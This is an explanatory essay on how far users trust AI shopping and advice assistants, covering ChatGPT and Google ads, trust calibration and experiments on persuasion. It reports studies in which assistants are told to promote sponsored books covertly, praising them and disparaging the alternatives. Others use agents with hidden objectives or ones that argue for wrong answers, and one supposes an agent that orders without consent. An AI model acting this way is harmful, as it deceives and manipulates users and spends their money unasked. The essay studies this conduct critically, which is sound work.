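By late 2026, both ChatGPT and Google's AI search carried advertising. OpenAI launched its ads in February. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers and ran ads in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. Only people on the Free and Go plans see the ads, and those on Plus, Pro and Enterprise do not, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe*.

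Google shows ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written parts of its search engine. Southern (2026), in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, reports that these ads are concentrated in apparel and electronics. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, describes a vacancy for an engineering director to build planned ads for Google's Gemini chatbot, which would use context from several messages to match ads to users.

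OpenAI states that it labels its ads, keeps them separate from ChatGPT's answers and does not let advertising influence those answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that ad selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, although a language model reads the conversation to suggest ads. The ad system then holds an auction, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026).

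If that separation holds, the answers aren't being used to sell anything, and users have no reason to trust them less because of the ads. ChatGPT is still close to being a selling agent, because advertisers in most campaigns now pay by the click or set bids aimed at a particular outcome, so OpenAI's income depends partly on what users do after seeing an ad. Users also can't check the separation from inside a chat, and it may change, since OpenAI says it will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT.

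### Trust held, trust deserved and trust required

A shopper needs hardly any trust to read a comparison of mattresses. They need more to give an agent their card details, and a great deal to let it order a mattress they can't return. Lee and See's graph compares the trust a user has with the trust the system deserves, but not with the trust that the system's next step requires. This third quantity is an addition to their model. The closest thing in their account is perceived risk, which combines with trust and other attitudes to form an intention to rely on a system.

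A simple calculation from decision theory gives a rough figure for the trust required. If a purchase gains the buyer G when the agent's advice is good and costs them L when it is bad, buying pays on average when the chance p that the advice is good satisfies:

p > L / (L + G)

Suppose a $400 mattress is worth $500 to a buyer it suits and nothing to a buyer it doesn't. G is then $100 and L is $400, so the buyer should be at least 80% sure. If the shop takes back unwanted mattresses and refunds all but $25, L falls to $25 and the requirement drops to 20%. The return policy changes neither the agent's advice nor how far the buyer trusts it. (As with the earlier shoppers, the percentages for trust are a convenience.)

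Sellers can also make a step seem to require less trust than it does. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription seems to require almost none, but the buyer may forget to cancel and be charged.

The table shows the three quantities for six invented buyers. The first five are considering the mattress sold without returns. The sixth is deciding whether to read a comparison, which requires a trust of 10.

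| Situation | Trust the buyer has | Trust the agent deserves | Trust the step requires | Diagnosis | Does the buyer go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wary buyer, poor agent | 30 | 30 | 80 | Calibrated trust, premature action | No |
| Wary buyer, good agent | 30 | 90 | 80 | Under-trust, premature if the agent presses | No |
| Trusting buyer, poor agent | 90 | 30 | 80 | Over-trust | Yes |
| Trusting buyer, good agent | 90 | 90 | 80 | Calibrated trust | Yes |
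| Half-convinced buyer, poor agent | 60 | 30 | 80 | Over-trust, premature action | No |
| Wary buyer, poor agent, small step | 30 | 30 | 10 | Calibrated trust | Yes |

If a pushy agent merits a trust level of 30 and the buyer's trust is also 30, the buyer is right to distrust it and their trust needs no correction. Raising that trust to 80 would win the sale, but the buyer would then trust the agent 50 points too much. The agent is pressing too early for a step that requires more trust than the buyer has in it. The operator could improve the agent, offer returns or ask the buyer for a smaller commitment.

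A buyer who wrongly distrusts a good agent misses out on a mattress that would probably have suited them. Evidence of the agent's record could help reduce this under-trust. Pressing for the sale would still be premature, even though the advice is sound, because a wary buyer can't tell a good agent's pressure from a bad one's.

When a buyer trusts a bad agent, they buy, and nothing looks wrong. Buying required no more trust than they had, so the step wasn't premature, and the shop records a sale just as it would with a good agent. The buyer may be content too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found no clear difference in how often people kept their book over a cash bonus, whether or not a chatbot had steered them towards sponsored books.

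A buyer who refuses can also trust the agent too much. The half-convinced buyer trusts the poor agent twice as much as it deserves, and avoids a bad purchase only because buying the mattress requires even more trust. The same buyer would wrongly accept a pillow that requires a trust level of 50.

Sales figures are therefore a poor measure of calibration. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*, expect conversational qualities that build calibrated trust to predict sales, but that should hold only if the agent deserves enough trust for the purchase. In their data, an AI agent on a matchmaking platform reached the closing stage in 72% of conversations but did not reach the required level of trust in any conversation, which is probably a case of premature action.

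An agent that places an order before the buyer has agreed is a more serious problem than one that only presses the buyer too early. Distrust normally protects people because they leave the automation off, but it can't protect a buyer whose agent orders without their agreement. That buyer relies on a system they distrust and gets the same bill as someone who trusted it too much, and better-calibrated trust would not have helped.

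Permission matters separately from trust. Someone may trust an assistant almost completely to choose their coffee and still want to decide when to spend the money. If the assistant orders without asking, it acts too soon, even though the person trusts its choice.

### Objections to calibration as a goal

Calibration describes how well a person's trust matches a system's trustworthiness, but it doesn't specify who should correct a mismatch. A buyer who meets a dozen shopping assistants in a year can't study the record, methods and contracts of each one, and shouldn't be blamed for failing to. Lee and See address most of their advice to designers, who should show a system's past performance, simplify its algorithms and explain its purpose in terms of the user's goals. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be preferable because people can understand it.

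This reply works well for a dairy plant, where misplaced trust spoils the milk and the owner wants operators to judge the equipment correctly. It is weaker for a shop, which may profit from misplaced trust, so someone other than the seller may have to help customers judge how far to trust the system.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object that studies often count how often people agree with and follow an AI system, and that researchers have linked this count to both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. For a selling agent, the count would be close to useless as a measure of either, because it would only record sales.

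The objection is fair, but it applies more to the measurement than to the goal. Measuring how often buyers accept good advice and, separately, how often they reject bad advice would identify those who say yes to everything. Counting agreement may also be less dominant than Benk and Sokol suggest, since fewer than half of the papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed measured behaviour at all.

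More fundamentally, Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits only some decisions. It requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, and the user's goals and options must stay fixed. Decision theorists call problems like this "small-world" problems. In "large-world" problems, the possible outcomes, and sometimes the goals, are partly unknown.

Their example is a hiker in fog at a fork in the trail, with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool was right about the distance, but following it may still have been a bad decision. The hiker might have done better to wait for the fog to clear or ask someone with more experience.

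Shopping involves both kinds of problem. How much a mattress costs today has a definite answer, but it is much harder to know whether it will still be comfortable in eight years or whether the buyer needs a new one. Benk and Sokol distinguish between choosing an option, choosing a way to decide, and working out what the goals and options are. An agent that asks whether the buyer prefers medium or firm has already treated the purchase as a matter of choosing an option, so its advice on firmness may be excellent even if the buyer doesn't need a mattress.

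An AI system may also change the user's beliefs, preferences or goals, which changes the standard for judging the system. Persuading people to want things is part of a seller's work. If someone comes for a $400 mattress and leaves delighted with a $1,200 one, the agent has served them well by the goals they now hold.

We could avoid this by using the buyer's original goals, but that would count against an agent that taught the buyer something useful about back pain. It seems better to ask whether the buyer still wants the purchase after learning what the seller stood to gain. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they told participants which books were sponsored, a disclosure ordinary shoppers seldom get, and then offered them the choice between book and cash again.

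Benk and Sokol also consider whether better mathematics is all that calibration needs. A 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues uses statistical decision theory to define the best level of reliance. Benk and Sokol argue that it works only once someone has settled the decision problem, because it assumes known utilities and an optimal benchmark. The mattress formula has the same weakness, since it assumes the buyer knows how much a good mattress is worth to them.

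They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and they do not claim that trust is irrelevant. For other problems, they want people and AI systems to work out goals, options and uncertainties together. With a selling agent, this could easily backfire because it would give the seller a say in what the buyer wants.

Their point that trusting an AI system is only one way to handle uncertainty is more useful to buyers. They draw on a list of strategies by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit that also includes rules and small steps. A buyer could make it a rule never to buy on the day of a recommendation, or order a pillow before trying the same shop's mattress. Either would offer some protection to a buyer who doesn't know how trustworthy the agent is.

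In *Trusting Automation*, Erin Chiou and John D. Lee (2023) give a two-way account of trust and argue that design should support a process of trusting rather than maximise or calibrate trust. They suggest that the automation's responsivity and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more for design than reliability and reliance.

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica R. Lee try to make responsivity measurable. They define it roughly as the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully as situations vary. Their working criteria include interpreting the person's feedback and taking initiative only when it suits the situation. They also note that a fast response can be a harmful interruption. The criteria come from a pilot project supported by the US Department of Defense, and the researchers had yet to turn them into a rubric and test it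 on people.

This objection is strong for selling agents, because measuring only whether trust is well calibrated doesn't show whether the agent acts prematurely. If a buyer with well-calibrated distrust refuses three times, the agent is still wrong to ask a fourth time.

But responsiveness can also help an agent sell. An agent that detects hesitation can slow down, or it can offer a discount that expires in ten minutes. Buyers still have to judge how trustworthy the agent is to tell whether its responses serve them, so responsivity can't replace calibration. One of Chiou and Jessica Lee's criteria requires the machine to put shared goals, such as a military commander's, first even when they conflict with the goals of the person working with it. In a shop, the closest equivalent of the commander is the owner, so an agent that met this criterion could put the owner's sale ahead of the buyer's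 refusal.

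## Experiments with assistants that give advice

Chat assistants are hard to judge even when nobody profits from their advice. The same assistant may get questions about both tax and rashes, and the person asking often can't check either answer. In the pasteurisation experiments, by contrast, the automatic pump did only one task and its operators could measure the milk.

The accuracy of AI assistants depends on the kind of question. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests AI models on mathematics, spatial puzzles, word lookup and questions it classes as unknowable, and compares how sure each model is with how often it is right. Nearly all the models did well on mathematics, but at least one was badly overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% right, but Claude Opus 4.6's confidence best matched its results. Someone who has tested an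 assistant on arithmetic has learned little about its spatial reasoning, so their trust needs high functional specificity, meaning that it should differ from task to task.

Wording is a poor guide too, because a fluent answer can read the same whether it is right or wrong. Asking the model how sure it is may not help. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports no clear difference between models' confidence in their right and wrong answers. The models also favoured their own answers, giving some wrong answers close to zero confidence when they came from the user and up to 60% when they came from the model.

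A company can also replace an assistant's model without changing the chat window. By the time Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) published *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4.5, the model they had tested. Users who had learned where GPT-4.5 tended to go wrong would have had to learn its successor's weaknesses afresh, and might not have known they needed to.

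### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge single answers. Across their experiments, 301 people each saw a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, which are all old now.

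To score the estimates, the researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and counted how often the right one had received the higher estimate. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. People who saw the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. So these models held some information about their own errors that their explanations did not pass on. (That is more encouraging than the 2026 result on overconfidence, but the two papers measured confidence differently.)

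Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People scored about the same with explanations of roughly 60 to 115 words (0.54) as with a bare statement of about nine words, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (0.57). In the terms of Lee and See's 2004 model, they were responding to something like etiquette.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but this is weaker evidence of over-trust than it looks. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone used to a better assistant would have looked overconfident on these questions. Participants could also hardly tell the good answers from the bad, which the difficulty of the questions doesn't explain as easily.

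Users also make the opposite mistake. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject a correct answer. They were apparently not very good at judging which questions were hard for the chatbot, and relying on that judgment led them into disuse.

### Learning from an assistant's record

People may do better once they have seen how an assistant performs. In the first of four experiments by Jones and colleagues, 123 students answered 30 two-option questions, half of them on physics, and then discussed five of these with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the participant's original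 answer.

Participants switched to the assistant's answer in 95% of these last conversations if it had always been right before, 80% if it had been right half the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. They had little confidence in their original answers, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. People learned from the assistant's record, as Lee and See would expect, but not enough. On a two-option question, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can do the opposite. Most of these students didn't do that, though they had little time to work it out in four conversations.

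Participants' self-confidence explains some of the result. The first four conversations covered questions they had felt very sure about, and agreement with the consistently wrong assistant fell from 56% to 35% in cases where it disagreed with them. The last conversation covered a question they had felt unsure about, and agreement rose again. The operators John Lee studied also handed over control more readily when they had little confidence in themselves.

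A good record could also mislead people. When the assistant that had always been right argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded participants in 96% of cases. The exact figure is uncertain because there were only 24 such cases, but these participants clearly weren't judging the last argument on its merits alone.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated how often the assistant had been wrong. Their averages for the three versions, from most to least reliable, were 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6, so they ranked the versions correctly. When asked how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life, they gave averages of 4.1, 3.9 and 2.5. They knew that the half-right assistant made more mistakes than the reliable one but were almost as willing to follow it, so in Lee and See's terms, their beliefs had changed much more than their intentions.

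Participants were also poor at working out the assistant's purpose. They could tell from its record that something was wrong, but not why. The researchers had told it to argue for wrong answers, but participants thought honest error about as likely as deliberate misdirection (5.7 against 5.9, for the version that was always wrong).

All this learning depended on being told the correct answers. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues' summary figures are that people followed a helpful assistant 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time when they got feedback. Without feedback the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers treat the two assistants as equally persuasive. (The rates are lower than in the first experiment, and the experiments chose the last question in different ways.)

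Lee and See point out that people can still check a system that only supplies information. This applies poorly to chat assistants, because people often ask them questions when they don't know the answer, and they may learn the outcome late or never.

Reliance also started high, and it fell more when the assistant was wrong than it rose when the assistant was right. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. This looks more like Muir and Moray's finding that operators begin with faith than like trust earned gradually through performance.

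Learning whether an answer is correct seems to influence people more than how the answer is presented. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers had labels giving sources or the system's confidence. The labels slightly changed first impressions, but the effect disappeared once participants found out whether the answer was correct.

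### How users describe hallucinations

Outside experiments, people usually find out about errors by accident. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked German-speaking users how their trust changes when they discover a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as plausible fact. Their online survey ran in December 2024 and early January 2025 and had four multiple-choice and 11 open questions about using ChatGPT. They recruited 192 people through their university, LinkedIn and email. Five had never used such a system, which left 187 for most of the questions. One researcher sorted the answers into themes and another checked the sorting.

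In the survey, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Asked about the effect on their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss. A few lost trust while taking the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination.

Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations lead people to recalibrate their trust rather than reject the system outright. The participants' answers support the claim that people don't reject the system better than the claim that they recalibrate. The survey didn't measure how accurate ChatGPT had been for each person, so we can't tell whether a participant's trust moved towards the right level or away from it. Someone whose trust stayed the same may have expected errors all along or ignored them.

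The survey found support for several influences known from earlier research: what users expect of the system, their past experience with it, their knowledge of the subject, how risky they think an error would be, and how much depends on the answer. The researchers add intuition, a quick sense that an answer looks wrong. This adds less to the 2004 model than they suggest, because Lee and See had already argued that feelings direct attention to places where something seems wrong. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had to rely mostly on intuition, and they did only slightly better than guessing.

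Ryser and colleagues keep Lee and See's three states but call trust that is too low "undertrust" instead of "distrust", a sensible change meant to stress what overly cautious users miss. They also define undertrust as insufficient reliance and overtrust as excessive reliance, which merges trust, an attitude, with reliance, a behaviour. Lee and See had kept the two separate.

The merger matters for one of their main themes, that people's trust in an assistant depends on the stakes. One participant trusted ChatGPT "100%" if a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% if the answer had to be right. The stakes change how much trust a user needs before acting on an answer, but they don't change ChatGPT's accuracy. Another participant would never trust ChatGPT with important questions outside their own knowledge, but relied on it heavily for everyday questions and purchases.

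Self-reports of checking need similar caution. In this survey, 38% said they always verified ChatGPT's answers and 11% said they never did. When Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American AI users in May 2025, 1.4% said they always checked and 3.9% said they never did. The samples and questions differed, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap. Some of Ryser and colleagues' participants also claimed to verify everything, then mentioned accepting ChatGPT's summaries without checking them.

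### Following an assistant without trusting it more

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) measured trust and decisions separately. They told 407 people in the United Kingdom about Harborview, an invented city planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, they decided again.

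The assistant's arguments were the same for everyone, but its presentation varied in two ways. Warmth meant adding greetings, praise and emojis. Contextualisation meant explaining its points through the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The experiment tested all four combinations of these, including neither and both, with about 100 participants each.

| Version of the assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Initial approvers who switched to rejection |
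|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, contextualised | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, contextualised | 8.2 points | 56% |

The plain version lowered confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or tailoring alone made the assistant less persuasive, but with both, its persuasiveness did not differ reliably from that of the plain version. The researchers suggest that praise and personal references may have revealed an intention to persuade, or that the extra material may have diluted the arguments. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer. When the analysis controlled for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant, but their interaction was.

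None of this had a detectable effect on decisions. Overall, 57% of those who had approved the budget changed their minds, compared with 9.5% of those who had rejected it. No group reconsidered without an assistant, so some of the switching might have happened anyway, but reconsidering alone seems unlikely to explain such a lopsided pattern.

The budget had no correct answer, so participants' decisions can't be used to identify over-trust, but their trust ratings provide some evidence of it. The researchers measured "competent trust" with three statements about whether the assistant was honest, had integrity and gave unbiased information. The average rating was 4.9 out of 7, on the side of agreement, although the researchers had instructed the assistant to argue one side and hadn't told participants. Many participants therefore trusted the assistant too much, at least to be unbiased.

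People who said they knew more about AI gave lower ratings on this scale, so they were probably more accurate. Yet they were more likely to end up rejecting the budget, the outcome the assistant's arguments supported. Both associations were modest. The researchers offer two explanations but tested neither. These participants may have overrated their ability to judge the advice, or they may have used it strategically without thinking highly of its source. The study measured AI literacy only by asking people how familiar they were with terms such as "token" and "prompt", so the measure may reflect confidence as much as knowledge.

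People with higher competent trust still relied on the assistant more, as Lee and See's model predicts. Emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the assistant, did not clearly predict their decisions, which doesn't fit the leading role Lee and See gave feeling. However, the two scales overlap heavily. Participants also filled them in after deciding, so following the assistant could have raised their ratings.

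In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) found a wider gap between trust and behaviour. They asked 240 Americans with stock market experience to rank three real but anonymised drug companies as investments. An assistant then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and participants ranked the companies again. The researchers assigned each of the six possible rankings equally often, so the assistant did not consistently argue for one that might have been the best choice.

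This experiment also tested two kinds of personalisation, separately and together. Style-based personalisation matched the assistant's manner to the participant's personality. Context-based personalisation framed the same evidence around the participant's age, work, income, household and values. Of the participants who received context-based personalisation, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of those who did not, and the group that received it moved closer to the assistant's ranking. Style-based personalisation had no reliable effect once the researchers corrected for the number of statistical tests.

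Context-based personalisation did not detectably change trust. Ratings of the assistant's performance averaged 5.41 out of 7 with personalisation and 5.25 without it, and ratings of its moral qualities averaged 5.05 and 4.98. Participants did say that the personalised assistant had influenced them more, and noticing the influence did not stop it from working. Trust ratings alone would have missed this effect.

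Participants who began further from the assistant's ranking moved further towards it, even though they judged its advice less correct. This is partly because they had more room to move. More experienced investors rated the assistant's moral qualities higher than less experienced ones did, but felt less influenced by it. This is roughly the reverse of the AI-literacy result, perhaps because investors can use what they know about shares to resist an argument about them, whereas knowing about AI doesn't help anyone judge whether a flood budget is too large.

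The two experiments' results on tailoring seem to conflict. Tailoring weakened the assistant's effect on confidence in Harborview but strengthened its effect on investment choices. Relevance may explain the difference, since a person's age and income bear on which shares suit them, while a hobby has little to do with flood barriers. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the two studies also measured different outcomes.

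Lee and See's model can account for people who follow an assistant without trusting it more, because it doesn't treat trust as the only cause of reliance. But it explains little about how arguments work. Unlike a pump, an assistant can give people reasons that change what they believe about the shares or the flood barrier without changing their opinion of the assistant. Their behaviour then looks like reliance on the system, though some of it may be ordinary persuasion by reasons they found good. Calibrating their trust in the assistant would do little to change that part.

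### Minutes and months

These experiments were short. The conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average, Rahman and colleagues limited theirs to ten minutes, and half of Yazan and colleagues' participants finished the whole study in about 12 minutes. Participants also had nothing of their own at stake in the advice, and they couldn't switch to another assistant or stop using one they disliked.

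Jones and colleagues' students got five rounds of clear feedback in a single sitting. In ordinary use, people discover errors much more slowly. If an assistant gets 5% of its answers wrong and a user checks one answer in ten at random, the user will discover an error about once in every 200 answers. At ten questions a week, that is once in 20 weeks, and by then the company may have changed the model.

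It isn't clear how longer use would change trust. People might learn which subjects an assistant handles badly, or they might stop checking its answers, as operators in the pasteurisation plants monitored less when their trust grew. Matching a user's style had a weak effect in one session, but Rahman and colleagues think it could matter more once a relationship has developed. Many of Ryser and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT daily or weekly, but they described their experience from memory at a single point, and there was no record of how often the answers had been right.

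## Experiments with assistants that promote products

The two experiments by Salvi and colleagues come closer to shopping than the advice experiments, in which the assistants had nothing to sell. The researchers recruited 2,012 American eBook readers, let each choose a book to receive afterwards, and secretly treated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

The catalogue held 5,495 real Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. Participants in the chat groups told an assistant what they wanted to read. The assistant ran on one of five leading models of the time (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b). Each search returned the five closest matches, and the software picked one at random to be the sponsored book, so on average the sponsored book suited the reader as well as the other four did.

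Salvi and colleagues preregistered both experiments, recording their predictions and analysis plans in advance. The first, in January 2026, had 1,209 participants in three groups. The search placement group used an ordinary search page that listed ten books, with the two sponsored ones first. The chat placement group saw the sponsored book first in the assistant's list, but every book kept its original description. In the active persuasion group, the assistant wrote its own descriptions, with instructions to promote the sponsored book strongly and never reveal that it was sponsored.

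The second experiment, in February, put 803 people in two more groups. One group's assistant pushed just as hard, but participants were warned that it would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label beside it. The other group's assistant was instructed to conceal its intent, avoid arousing suspicion, and keep its descriptions about equally long.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Said they noticed bias | Detection accuracy | Kept the book over $1 | Change after debriefing |
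|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Active persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labels and a warning | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed intent | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

People choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Search placement did not clearly raise that share, and chat placement did not clearly raise it above search. Instructing the model to persuade raised the share by 34 percentage points over chat placement, which is nearly half of the people who would otherwise have chosen another book. No model was reliably more persuasive than the rest.

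Salvi and colleagues stress that active persuasion by a chatbot nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, compared with search placement. This comparison slightly overstates the chatbot's advantage, because the chatbot gave a sales pitch while the search page only positioned the books on the page. The difference would have been smaller if the search page had included enthusiastic advertising copy for the sponsored books.

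### How the assistants persuaded

The researchers sorted the assistants' techniques into eleven kinds. Six make a book seem more attractive: inflated praise, appeals to popularity, links to the reader's own tastes, flattering claims that the catalogue can't confirm, falsehoods, and treating sponsorship as a sign of quality. The other five make a book seem less attractive: caveats, flat descriptions, unfavourable comparisons, unconfirmed complaints and false criticisms. Three AI models then coded all the conversations from the persuasion groups, and a technique counted only if all three found it.

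When assistants actively tried to persuade users, inflated praise was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for unsponsored ones. Links to the reader's tastes were 65 points more common, unconfirmed flattering claims 43 points and appeals to popularity 33 points. False claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points. Unsponsored books got caveats 55 points more often and flat descriptions 42 points more often, and their descriptions were 67 words shorter on average.

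Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the assistant had hedged about the alternatives or described them flatly. Connecting the book to the reader's tastes also predicted the choice, but less strongly. Inflated praise didn't, probably because nearly every sponsored book got it. These are correlations, since the assistants chose their techniques during the conversation. If a reader already seemed interested in the sponsored book, the assistant may have responded with a more personal pitch.

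In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) gave each of 233 people one of three AI agents: a neutral agent, an agent with a hidden objective, or an agent with both a hidden objective and a set of established psychological tactics. Both manipulative agents swayed people's decisions about matters such as purchases and personal conflicts, and the agent with only a hidden objective could be as effective as the one with tactics.

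Checking facts would have done little to protect the readers in Salvi and colleagues' study, because most of the bias lay in how carefully the assistant described each book. Readers would have had to compare the descriptions, which they could have done by asking for the same details about every book. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user prompt of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models. This result covers only what the models recommend, and shoppers might still choose badly from a table.

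### What users noticed

After the task, Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, towards which books. They defined detection accuracy as the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, and gave a score of zero to anyone who had noticed no bias.

The low scores came mostly from people who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of the active persuasion group reported any, but about 80% of the books those people named were sponsored. In the placement groups, the few people who reported bias did little better than chance. In Lee and See's terms, most users learned little about the assistant's purpose. The performance they could see was a set of relevant, well-written suggestions, which an honest assistant would also have produced.

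Concealment lowered the share of people who reported bias to 14.6%, close to the share in the placement groups. It also made the assistant much less persuasive, because the assistant toned down its personal appeals and described the other books more fully. Even so, 40.7% chose a sponsored book.

The figure for the labelled group is hard to interpret. About 60% of these participants reported no bias, despite the warning and the labels. Some may have overlooked both, while others may have seen the labels and decided that an openly sponsored suggestion isn't biased. Because the question was about bias rather than promotion, 35.1% may well understate how many people knew that the assistant was promoting books.

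Participants in an earlier experiment detected the promotion much more often. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024) asked 528 people in the United Kingdom to choose between two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, for a hypothetical purchase. Participants first had ten minutes with a GPT-4 shopping assistant instructed to favour one of the novels subtly, without lying. The researchers estimate that 36% would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it instead.

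Despite the paper's title, 61% of participants said the assistant was trying to influence them, and nearly all of those named the right book. But Werner and colleagues had told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, and had offered £2 for correct answers about the steering. They also had no unsteered group, so "yes" was always the right answer and participants who were merely suspicious would have scored well. Salvi and colleagues gave their unlabelled groups no warning and no such payment. These differences could explain much of the gap between 61% and 22%.

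Werner and colleagues found that the steering also worked on people who noticed it, so noticing a seller's purpose is evidently not enough to cancel its influence. The effect was somewhat stronger among those who didn't notice, but the difference was only marginally significant.

Advertisements can also appear in answers to people who aren't shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, had 179 Americans use a chatbot for about half an hour on tasks such as writing a story, planning meals or drafting a cover letter. The researchers told them the study was about the chatbot's personality. One group got ordinary answers, another got answers with advertisements worked into the text, and a third got the same kind of advertisements with a "Sponsored" link. Each group was split between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. OpenAI, by contrast, says it keeps ads outside ChatGPT's answers.

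Depending on the advertising group, 67% to 88% of participants noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertisements. One person said, "I felt like it was just giving suggestions." Suggestions can reasonably include brand names, so users can't tell from a brand name alone why the chatbot mentioned it.

In all three studies, many people missed promotion in a conversation. The share who miss it depends heavily on what people know beforehand and how researchers ask, so the studies don't support a single estimate.

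### Whether the readers trusted too much

Most readers in Salvi and colleagues' study took the sponsored book when the assistant pushed it hard, and few noticed the push. This doesn't establish that they over-trusted the assistant, because the study measured neither their trust in it nor how much trust it deserved.

Before the task, participants rated their general trust in AI systems to give useful recommendations and their trust in new AI technologies such as ChatGPT. These ratings describe their disposition to trust AI. After the task, participants answered questions about their experience, their satisfaction and their confidence in the book, but not about their trust in the assistant, so the study shows only their reliance on it.

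Random sponsorship also makes it hard to say whether following the assistant was a mistake. Suppose a reader would value the five books at $6, $5, $4, $3 and $2, so that a random one is worth $4 on average. By following the assistant, a reader who would have found the $6 book without help loses $2 on average, while one who would have picked blindly loses nothing on average. Nobody measured how well each book suited its reader, so we can't tell which case was more common.

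Still, the assistant's promotion of one of the five books was no guide to which one to read, because the software had selected that book at random. Some readers very probably took the promotion as a sign that the book suited them. That reliance would be misplaced even if the book turned out to be good.

Participants could keep the book they had picked or take $1 instead. They kept their books at similar rates in all five groups, with no statistically significant differences. Salvi and colleagues treat this as evidence that people wanted the books they picked, arguing that if the assistant had merely pressured them, they would have taken the dollar.

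The test is weaker than it sounds because most people in every group took $1 over a book that sold for around $7. In a pilot, a $2 offer tempted almost everyone. The typical participant therefore had little reason to study the alternatives or resist a suggestion. A buyer spending $400 on a mattress might be harder to steer.

A reader's decision to keep a book also doesn't show that the book suits them, because a reader who believes an assistant's exaggerated claims about how gripping a novel is will want to keep it. Readers' confidence that the book was a good fit was about equal in all the groups too, but they gave that rating before they had read a page. Asking them again a month later would have been more informative.

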